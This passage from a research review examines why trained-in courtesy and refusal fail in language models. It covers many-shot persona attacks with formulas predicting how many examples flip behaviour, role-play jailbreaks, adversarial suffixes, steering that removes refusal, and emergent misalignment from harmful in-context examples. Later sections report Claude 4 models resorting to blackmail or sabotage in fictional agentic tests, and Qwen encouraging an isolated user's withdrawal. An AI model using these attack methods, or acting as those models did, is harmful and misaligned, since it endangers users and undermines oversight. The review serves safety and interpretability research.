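| Lin and colleagues, Llama 2 chat model | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
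| Zhang and colleagues, supervised tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed models' token rankings less than training by imitation did. Averages like these could hide large changes at a few important positions, so *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked only at positions where the base and tuned models diverged strongly. At these positions, the tuned model's first choice was also the base model's first choice about 30 per cent of the time. It was among the base model's top three choices over 80 per cent of the time for one training method and over 90 per cent for another.

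These results support the idea that tuning mostly reweights options the base model already had, but the support is weaker for courtesy and refusal. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the small share of tokens that tuning changed most consisted largely of style and safety words, such as thanks, apologies, words that introduce a caveat and words that begin a refusal. The later comparisons involve training for reasoning, which changed different words. Supervised tuning mostly changed words used to describe tasks and format answers, while reinforcement learning more often changed words related to counting and calculation.

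*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did. On harmful requests followed by an opening that favoured compliance, there were about 45 such tokens at the first few positions of a reply, compared with 30 on ordinary requests. The paper takes this as a sign that safety training was incomplete. However, the count can never fall to zero, because probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of some tokens must lower that of others. Most of the tokens were formatting and punctuation rather than harmful words. The base model was also Llama 3.1 while the tuned model was Llama 3, so some of the difference may be unrelated to safety training.

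Lin and colleagues also gave base models a general instruction and three examples of well-structured, polite answers with safety caveats. The prompted models matched or surpassed some tuned versions on a test of helpfulness, clarity, safety and other qualities. If three examples can produce much of an assistant's manner in an untuned model, other examples could plausibly outweigh that manner in a tuned one.

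### Examples as evidence for a different character

Bigelow and colleagues measured this kind of pull directly. Their formula for the log-odds that a model will answer in a given persona is

log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ·*N*^(1−α).

*N* is the number of example answers in the prompt, all consistent with the persona. *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, so it is strongly negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. γ measures how much evidence the examples provide, and α measures how quickly their value diminishes. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount. At 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling it takes four times as many examples. As before, *m* is the steering strength, and *a* is the change in log-odds per unit of *m*.

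These log-odds convert to a probability by *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds)). One equation in the paper has them with the opposite sign, which would make the persona less likely as examples accumulated.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that the speaker has the persona. Each example supports this hypothesis, so an ideal reasoner would add a fixed amount to the log-odds per example. Earlier studies had found that each further example has less effect on language models, so Bigelow and colleagues raise *N* to the power 1 − α. They treat steering as a change to the prior belief because it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains.

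In the previous formula, *b* combines the starting model's log-odds for the persona with whatever tuning has subtracted from them. Because *b* does not depend on *N*, the trained-in term remains in the sum at full size however many examples the prompt contains. The persona appears once the examples contribute more than *b* takes away.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to five personas: the "dark triad" of personality traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two kinds of nihilism, one about morality and one about the meaning of life. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was yes for half of them, so a model could not score well by agreeing with everything. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's logits and tested the formula on steering strengths they had not used to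 fit it.

The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, though the 70B model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula also worked outside personas, with a correlation of 0.96 when the examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to swap the labels in a task about the tone of financial news.

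### How many examples flip the behaviour

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

*N** = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented values *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −6 + √*N*, so the behaviour flips at 36 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the behaviour flips at 16 examples, and if steering subtracts 2, it flips at 64.

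| Examples in the prompt | Steering subtracts 2 | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The percentages are the chances that the model answers in the persona. With no steering, going from 16 to 64 examples raises the chance from 12 to 88 per cent, although the log-odds rise by only 4. The term that opposes the persona is −6 in every row of the middle column, so in this calculation the increase does not come from a safeguard suddenly switching off, though it might look that way to someone watching the replies.

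In this example, if further training of the same kind lowered *b* from −6 to −12, the flip would come at 144 examples instead of 36. That would be a real improvement, but a long enough prompt would still succeed as long as each example continued to add something.

The predicted flipping points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. But the formula has a limited range, because very strong steering made the models answer at random, even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which it described better than it did individual answers. Most of the evidence concerns single yes-or-no answers rather than full replies, which might begin politely but not stay polite.

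### What tuning does to the prior

Bigelow and colleagues tested only tuned models, so they could not tell how much of *b* came from tuning. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a base model with its tuned version. They used a related formula that separates the model's prior probability for each kind of behaviour from its knowledge of what that behaviour looks like. This knowledge determines how well the model can recognise and continue examples of the behaviour.

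Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, giving each as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Some examples showed ordinary skills, and others showed compliance with harmful requests or answers from unpleasant personas. Tuning had lowered the prior probability of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples both versions produced them. The researchers conclude that tuning changed the model's prior probabilities without removing its ability to learn the behaviours from the prompt.

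This is close to the comparison that the outweighed view calls for, but the most informative part of the result is hard to read because, with enough examples, both models approach certainty, and probabilities near 1 hide differences in log-odds. If the base model reached log-odds of +10 and the tuned model +6, the trained-in term would still contribute its full 4, yet the probabilities would be 99.995 and 99.75 per cent. A graph of probabilities would look almost the same if the trained-in term had vanished and both models had reached +10.

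Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of supervised tuning mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, changed the models' knowledge of all five sources and made them worse at predicting even the favoured one. So tuning can change the underlying abilities, and how well the reweighting picture fits depends on the type and amount of training.

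### Harmful examples and competing instructions

Examples can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families harmful examples from one narrow subject, followed by harmless questions on other subjects. With 16 examples, the models gave misaligned answers between 1 and 24 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the subject. In some cases two examples were enough. Explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent misaligned answers, and larger models were usually more susceptible.

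Afonin and colleagues suggested that the model's safety objectives conflicted with its tendency to follow the context. To test this, they added an instruction about which to put first. Misalignment fell when they instructed the models to put safety first and rose when they instructed them to put the context first.

The graded results are what one would expect if separate contributions add up. A misalignment rate of 1 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6, and 24 per cent to about −1.2. The examples made the safe answer less likely, but even in the worst case it remained more likely than the misaligned one. These rates are averages over many questions, so the misaligned answer may have become more likely on a few of them.

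The effect of the instructions is weaker evidence that safety is outweighed rather than unused or suppressed. An instruction to put safety first could strengthen a safety component that was already active, supply a cue that the component had been missing, or reduce the inhibition on it. In all three cases, the instruction to follow the context raises misalignment because it strengthens the examples' influence. The experiment shows that safety and context-following trade off in these models, but it does not show whether they compete at the output or earlier.

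### Competing pushes inside a model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, looked for such a conflict inside a model. They told Llama 2 chat models to complete a factual sentence truthfully in one word, without using a particular forbidden word. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in whether the forbidden word was the right answer, so the researchers could measure the conflict's effect. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold on average, a fall of about 7 in log-odds.

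At the last position in the prompt, the residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model is a sum of 1,057 parts: the token's initial representation, 1,024 outputs from attention heads (the units that make up each layer's attention mechanism), and 32 outputs from the blocks that process each position separately. Wang and colleagues took a run in which the right answer was allowed and replaced one part with its value from the run in which the answer was forbidden, holding the other parts fixed. The resulting drop in the log-odds of the right answer measured that part's direct contribution to the conflict.

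Replacing the 35 most important parts made the right answer less likely by as much as replacing all 1,057. The number was almost the same in larger models, with 36 parts in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the remaining parts made the forbidden word more likely. The parts together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but the two were close for small groups of parts and closer in the two larger models.

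Wang and colleagues call the most important heads suppressors, but these heads do something closer to outweighing. On average, the top ten gave about 20 per cent of their attention to the forbidden word, against less than 1 per cent for the other heads, and they tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to. They did this more strongly when the forbidden word was the right answer, which suggests that the model had still computed the answer. The model's wrong answers also fit this explanation, because it usually chose the word that would have ranked next after the right answer and its close variants, as if only the scores of the top words had been lowered.

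The method cannot entirely rule out suppression in the stricter sense. If a head that recalls the fact had stopped contributing when the answer was forbidden, that loss would also have counted towards the drop. But the heads with the largest effect were ones that made the word less likely, so at least much of the drop came from opposition at the output.

The mechanism was also more complicated than a sum of 35 numbers suggests. The important heads worked in different ways, and Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determined where even one of them attended. Some heads responded to the wrong cue. In one case the forbidden word was irrelevant and the right answer was California, which the model gave with 96.3 per cent probability. A passing mention of California elsewhere in the instructions cut this to 17.7 per cent, because the heads attended to the mention and lowered the word's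 probability. Restoring the three most important heads to their earlier state raised the probability to 59.9 per cent, and restoring four other parts as well raised it to 94.3 per cent. A behaviour can therefore be outweighed by an effect that has little to do with the meaning of the prompt.

*Forbidden Facts* shows that a chat model can settle a conflict by adding up opposing contributions, but not that it settles conflicts over safety this way. In its experiment, obedience to an instruction outweighed a fact learned in pre-training, whereas when refusal or courtesy fails, the trained-in behaviour is what loses.

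### The same behaviour from different internal states

Apart from *Forbidden Facts*, nearly all the evidence for this view comes from what models write or the probabilities they assign. A formula can predict these accurately without describing what happens inside the model. On seven tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, while three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They say their results are compatible with models being Bayesian learners but do not prove it.

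The invented example with a flipping point at 36 examples shows why a good fit is not enough to establish that the safety component is outweighed rather than weakened. Suppose that safety training accounts for the whole of *b*. In the outweighed case, the safety component contributes −6 throughout and the examples contribute √*N*. In a second case, the examples also weaken the component, so that it contributes −6 + √*N*/2, and they contribute only √*N*/2 directly. The total is −6 + √*N* in both cases, so the predictions about the model's answers are identical. At 144 examples, however, the component contributes −6 in the first case and 0 in the second.

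Bigelow and colleagues partly answer this, because they also intervened inside the model. The effects of steering and examples added up across a wide range of prompts, and they found no sign that a longer prompt made the model less responsive to steering in log-odds. But steering comes from the experimenter, so its success does not show that the model's own safety components still have an effect.

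A more direct test would compare versions of one model that had received different amounts of safety training. Researchers could give each version the same growing list of examples and plot the log-odds of the trained-in behaviour instead of its probability. If the behaviour is outweighed, the lines should stay parallel, because the contribution of each version's safety training stays constant, whereas they should converge if the examples gradually suppress the behaviour. Even parallel lines would be evidence only about the total contribution of safety training, which could stay the same while some of its components were suppressed and others compensated.

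Showing that the components are still active requires measuring them in a context where the behaviour fails. Swain and Dutta found that the refusal feature they identified as most critical in Gemma-3-4B-IT stayed active during successful attacks, but this is a single feature in a small model.

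## The view that the context never calls on the behaviour

Suppression and outweighing both assume that the input activates the trained-in behaviour. A third view holds that in many contexts where the behaviour fails to appear, the input never activates it. On this view, courtesy and refusal are traits of a character that the model plays when it answers a user, and text that casts the model as someone else does not call on them. In the apple-tree quarrel, the next words belong to one of two angry gardeners, so the model predicts what such a person would write.

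### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues set out this idea as the persona selection model, and credit earlier writers with most of it. They argue that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, their name for the later stages of training, refines one persona, the Assistant, and users of an AI product mainly interact with that persona. The Assistant differs from the model roughly as a character in a novel differs from its author.

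On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain emergent misalignment, since a person who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader misalignment disappears, because writing it on request is no sign of malice. By the same reasoning, thousands of polite replies would teach a model that the Assistant is polite, but very little about how gardeners talk on a forum.

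The simplest support for this view comes from text without a chat template. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line request for a poem about cats without a template. The model treated the line as part of a data file for a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. In their experience, tuned models usually continue such text much as base models do.

A model may not reply as an assistant even when the chat template is used. Claude Opus 4.5 once received a properly formatted user message that contained only a placeholder, of the kind programmers write where a prompt will later go. It replied with many lines of Python, probably because it took the whole conversation, including the template's markers, for part of a computer program.

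A thought experiment from the same work shows how a behaviour can disappear without being suppressed. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the denial is honest because Bob is answering, and Alice's knowledge remains intact but unused. Courtesy could disappear from the quarrel in the same way.

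### What training may change besides the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the tuned model is still a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. Between these, training may have added a mechanism that chooses among personas, or a filter that all simulated text passes through. If training built a behaviour into the simulator or the filter, that behaviour would not depend on the Assistant being present.

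Two of their observations suggest that some behaviours are like this. In the first, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with mass poisoning, and says a coin will decide between them. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's turn. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent, a difference of about 4.5 in log-odds, where a fair coin would give 0. The preference held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave the two results close to even odds.

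In the second, the same model received the opening of instructions for producing a biological weapon, laid out as an ordinary document. It changed the subject every time. The trained-in aversion to extreme harm evidently operates outside the assistant dialogues in which developers taught it. Perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes, or perhaps the model itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's.

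Evidence from inside models is also mixed. Feature dictionaries trained on a base model usually work well on its tuned version, which suggests that tuning mostly reuses the base model's features. But researchers have also found features that exist only after tuning. In one comparison these made up less than 1 per cent of the total, but they often concern refusal, false information or the markers of the chat template. Marks and colleagues say that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether such features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch.

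One answer may not cover every trained-in behaviour. The topic of biological weapons may trigger a refusal wherever it appears, while courtesy may depend on who is supposed to be speaking.

### Locating the Assistant among other characters

If courtesy belongs to a character, a researcher should be able to find that character in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer adopted the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They averaged the residual stream over each role's remaining answers to get a vector for that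 role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

*v* = mean activation as the Assistant − mean activation over all fully played roles.

The projection of a new activation onto this direction measures how close the model is to its default character. Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone, without the Assistant. In every model, the leading direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as analyst and reviewer. When Lu and colleagues then placed the Assistant on this direction, it lay within 3 per cent of the range from one end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27 per cent of the range from either end. The leading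 direction was also fairly well aligned with the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle of each network, where 1 would mean the directions were identical.

The axis has much to do with tone. In a parallel analysis of 240 traits, the leading direction had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. In Llama, the traits nearest to the default Assistant included patience and diplomacy, and the furthest included pettiness and sarcasm. A model that moves away from the Assistant therefore moves towards characters who are often less polite, but also towards others such as poets and hermits.

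Some of this structure comes from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models and used it to steer two base models as they completed sentences about the speaker's job or personality. When steered towards the Assistant, the base models more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant, and as friendly, kind or helpful. Base models apparently already represent a courteous, professional person, whom post-training can turn into the Assistant.

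Training on fiction gives separate evidence that models learn manners and other habits together, as parts of a character. The assistant in *Story Imprinting* (2026) was trained on stories in which two rival types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, reacted differently to the same trigger. The assistant's own reactions after training showed which type had influenced it. The paper reports that helpful, polite characters, who resembled the assistant, influenced it most. When a system prompt (the standing instruction at the head of a conversation) made the assistant sarcastic, the sarcastic characters influenced it more. The change of tone therefore altered which learned habits appeared, including habits unrelated to tone.

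### Conversations that drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis by having other language models play the user. Each of the three models they studied had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional support and the philosophy of AI. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user, to reduce the influence of any one model's style.

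Coding and writing conversations stayed close to the Assistant end. Conversations about emotional difficulties, or about whether the model might be conscious, moved steadily away from it in all three models. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near that end. It moved away when users shared something painful, asked it to write in a particular voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience.

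The researchers call this drift, but the model's previous position had little effect on its next one. The content of the latest user message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. This is roughly what one would expect if each message set the model's position anew, and it fits the idea that the Assistant appears when a message calls for it.

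In one conversation, Qwen returned to the Assistant character. The first message cast the model as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests from far outside the Assistant's usual range. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, and the replies moved back into that range. Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests until then, but it refused the next one in half of the samples. The original instruction was still in the conversation, and nobody had altered the model's activations. This is the closest the study comes to supplying a missing cue and watching the behaviour return. However, it is only one conversation, and the request Qwen refused was different from the ones it had granted.

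Other conversations show that moving away from the Assistant does not remove every trained-in behaviour at once. In one, Qwen promised an isolated and distressed user that it would always be there to listen, supported the user's withdrawal from other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. Its replies were no longer cautious, but they stayed warm throughout.

### An absent cue or an active push

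A low position on the axis does not show what caused it. The activation is a sum of many contributions, so the projection may have fallen because fewer components pushed towards the Assistant or because more pushed the other way. And because the axis runs from the average role to the Assistant, it does not distinguish becoming less like the Assistant from becoming more like other characters.

Steering confirms that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the Assistant, the models took on their assigned roles more fully. Qwen, playing an economist, normally said Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

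The researchers also used 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful role with a harmful question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given only the question. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers considerably, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless, and less often because it refused outright. As with any success with steering, this does not show why the models originally failed.

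Constant steering can also damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers devised a gentler method called activation capping. At selected points in the network it replaces the activation *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a floor. If the projection *h*·*v* is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3*v* to bring the projection up to 5. The researchers set the floor at about the typical value for the Assistant's own replies.

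In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to the role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the cut at roughly 50 per cent. Both figures may be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues used the same attacks and tests to choose the best settings. When they replayed the worrying conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged a user's delusions, and it suggested that the isolated user seek out other people.

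If capping cuts harmful answers by 60 per cent, rates of 65 to 88 per cent would fall to roughly 26 to 35 per cent, still many times the rate for the same questions without a role. If the attacks worked only by leaving the Assistant out, restoring it should have removed nearly all the harmful answers. One possible reason for the remainder is that the harmful role also pushes the model directly towards harmful answers. Another is that one line in activation space captures only part of the Assistant, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

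There is some evidence for a direct push. The researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an innocent question, then followed each with harmful requests. The further a model's first reply lay from the Assistant, the more harmful answers it gave afterwards, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave any. But the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, although both lie about equally far from the Assistant. Moving away from the Assistant seems to remove a protection, and how harmful the answers then become depends largely on the character that replaces it. Similarly, reducing the assistant-persona feature in GPT-4o did little harm unless a malicious persona was also active.

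The answer may also depend on which part of the model one examines. A prompt could suppress the Assistant persona, and the components for courtesy and refusal could then become inactive because they no longer receive input from it. A researcher who measured only the courtesy component would find that nothing had triggered it and would miss the suppression of the persona. Researchers could separate the fall along the axis into each component's contribution, as Wang and colleagues did for the forbidden word. This would show whether contributions toward the Assistant had shrunk or contributions against it had grown.

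### Switching the chat template on and off

A chat template is a cue that researchers can remove without changing the question. Maczan (2026) did this in *As a Language Model* with eight tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, none larger than 9 billion parameters. The trained-in behaviour studied was the disclaimer that the model is only an AI or has no feelings. Each tuned model answered with and without its template, and its base model answered in plain text.

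The study used ten prompts of each of four kinds, including questions about the model itself and factual questions as a control. With ten answers to each prompt, it collected 9,600 answers in all. A language model scored them, and its scoring of disclaimers matched a human's on all 87 answers that Maczan checked. The table gives the averages for questions about the model itself. The last column shows how strongly the answers refer to the model, on a scale from 0 to 2.

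| Condition | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers claiming experience | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Tuned model, no template | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
| Tuned model, with template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

In all eight models, the template made disclaimers more common and claims of experience rarer. The averages look more like a graded effect than the switch Maczan describes. Without the template, the tuned models still gave disclaimers 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for the base models, so disclaimers do not depend wholly on the template. In log-odds, tuning alone adds about 1.4, and the template adds about 0.7. Roughly two-thirds of the increase therefore remains without the template, perhaps because a question about being an AI is itself a cue.

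Removing the template also changed what the models talked about. Self-reference fell by about a third, and so did disclaimers. Some or all of the drop in disclaimers could therefore be because the models wrote less about themselves and had fewer occasions to add them. Still, claims of experience became much more common, so the template affects how a model describes itself as well as how often.

Maczan next computed a disclaimer direction in three of the models, again as a difference between two averages. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a disclaimer when Maczan steered the models along this direction.

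| Model | No template | No template, direction added | With template | With template, direction added | With template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 53 | 52 | 70 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 65 |

Adding the direction to a model without its template raised the rate of disclaimers to at least the level the template produces, so the mechanism for producing them was evidently still available. As a control, a random direction of the same size had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered the rate by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the real direction lowered it by only 10, so the subtraction result for Qwen is weak evidence. The 30-point increase from adding the direction is more convincing, since the random direction lowered the rate.

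When Maczan steered against the disclaimer direction, disclaimers fell but claims of experience mostly stayed the same. If disclaimers had been suppressing those claims, the claims should have increased. The directions for the two behaviours were also not opposites. For this pair of behaviours, the template seems to raise one and lower the other separately.

Disclaimers are only a rough guide to courtesy, and none of this work measures courtesy directly. Maczan did not score politeness or hedging, Lu and colleagues followed the Assistant through long conversations without counting polite replies, and Marks and colleagues give examples of document continuation but no rates. The evidence that politeness depends on the Assistant being present comes mainly from where traits lie in activation space. A simple experiment would present the same quarrel as a bare document, as a user's message and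 late in a friendly conversation, and score the model's output for courtesy in each case.

### Training that reaches only some situations

If a behaviour depends on cues, it should fail most in settings that training left out. This happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where they acted on their own with software tools. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chat without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible, after considering whether another part of training had encouraged the misbehaviour. They suggest that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in such stories.

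Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The persona selection model would predict this if safety training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude. But Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name was at most one of several cues.

To close the gap, Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude on thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, with replies in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent. Training on ordinary chats, in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios and used about a twenty-eighth as much data.

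That last result counts against a simple version of the view. The advice came entirely from chats without tools, yet it changed what the model did with tools, so the unfamiliar format was not an absolute barrier. The result is compatible with a more flexible version, in which good advice changes how the model represents the Assistant's character, and the improved character then appears in more settings. Narrow training seems to produce narrow results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

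The researchers also trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. This cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, which they take as support for the view that the model falls back on its pre-training. But making the starting model more likely to behave well would also reduce blackmail if safety training were active but too weak.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from similar documents, which the company added between pre-training and post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Whether the documents showed good or bad AIs made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. The improvements at Anthropic, however, lasted through later reinforcement learning.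 These results need not conflict, because the companies used different models, documents and tests. But such documents evidently do not guide a model's behaviour in every unfamiliar setting.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with most contexts not triggering the trained behaviour, but it is equally consistent with other influences outweighing the behaviour when it is triggered.

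### Failures inside an ordinary assistant turn

Many failures happen even when every obvious cue is present. Wei and colleagues sent most of their altered prompts to the models as ordinary user messages, and the conversations that drifted used a normal template throughout. If the markers that open an assistant's turn were enough to elicit the Assistant's behaviour, these replies should have been safe.

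Defenders of the view can reply that the markers are only one cue. A user can assign the model another role without changing the template, and the activations then move away from the Assistant even though the reply still begins in the usual place. Similar failures occurred with the request that consisted of a placeholder and with a request to repeat one word many times, which eventually led a model to produce text resembling its pre-training data.

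This reply works less well for the strings of near-gibberish that Zou and colleagues found by automated search, which make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Such a string does not suggest a different speaker. Marks and colleagues think it exploits a fault in the model to force a compliant opening, after which compliance is the most plausible continuation. They say the model is still playing the Assistant, but badly. In effect, they concede that a trained-in behaviour can fail while the character it belongs to is present, so the explanation must be closer to suppression or outweighing.

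If every failure counts as proof that some cue was missing, the view also becomes impossible to refute and predicts nothing. Its defenders need to name the cue before they test whether supplying it restores the behaviour. Naming one will be hardest when a harmful request is plainly worded and the model is clearly answering as the Assistant, because safety training used requests of exactly that kind.

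## Reading activations to find where recognition of harm stops leading to refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm, and that recognition has to make refusal likely. A context in which the model fails to refuse could disrupt either step. If the model no longer recognizes the harm, that suggests the refusal behaviour was not triggered. If it recognizes the harm and complies anyway, the second step has failed, and all three explanations remain possible. Researchers have tried to find which step fails by reading a model's activations while it processes harmful requests that it wrongly accepts.

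### One formula, two token positions

Most of this work uses the familiar difference between average activations, taken at one layer and token position:

*v* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / |*m*₁ − *m*₀|,

where *m*₁ is the average for harmful requests and *m*₀ the average for harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of 1, and the projection of a new activation *h* is the dot product *h*·*v*. If harmful requests average 6 and harmless ones average 2, a new request that scores 5 resembles the harmful ones in this respect. Anything in the activation at right angles to *v* has no effect on the score.

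The formula picks up every difference between the two sets, including ones the researcher did not intend. A safety-tuned model refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests and accepts nearly all harmless ones, so the direction could represent either whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it.

Token position helps to separate recognition of harm from refusal. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of the request can reflect the whole request but none of the chat-template tokens that follow. The activation at the last template token can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the first token of its reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used a direction from these later tokens, and removing that direction largely stopped models from refusing. Many researchers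 then assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

### Separating a judgement of harm from a push to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when the template tokens after it are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore added two groups of mistakes to the usual comparison, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. For each group, they checked whether the activations were closer to those of refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

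| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. The directions computed at the two positions also differ. In Llama 2 they are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

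Zhao and colleagues then steered Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 along each direction. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone could not show that the directions did different things. The researchers therefore added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request called for an affirmative answer instead of the usual refusal.

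For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the models normally answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No". Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produced "No".

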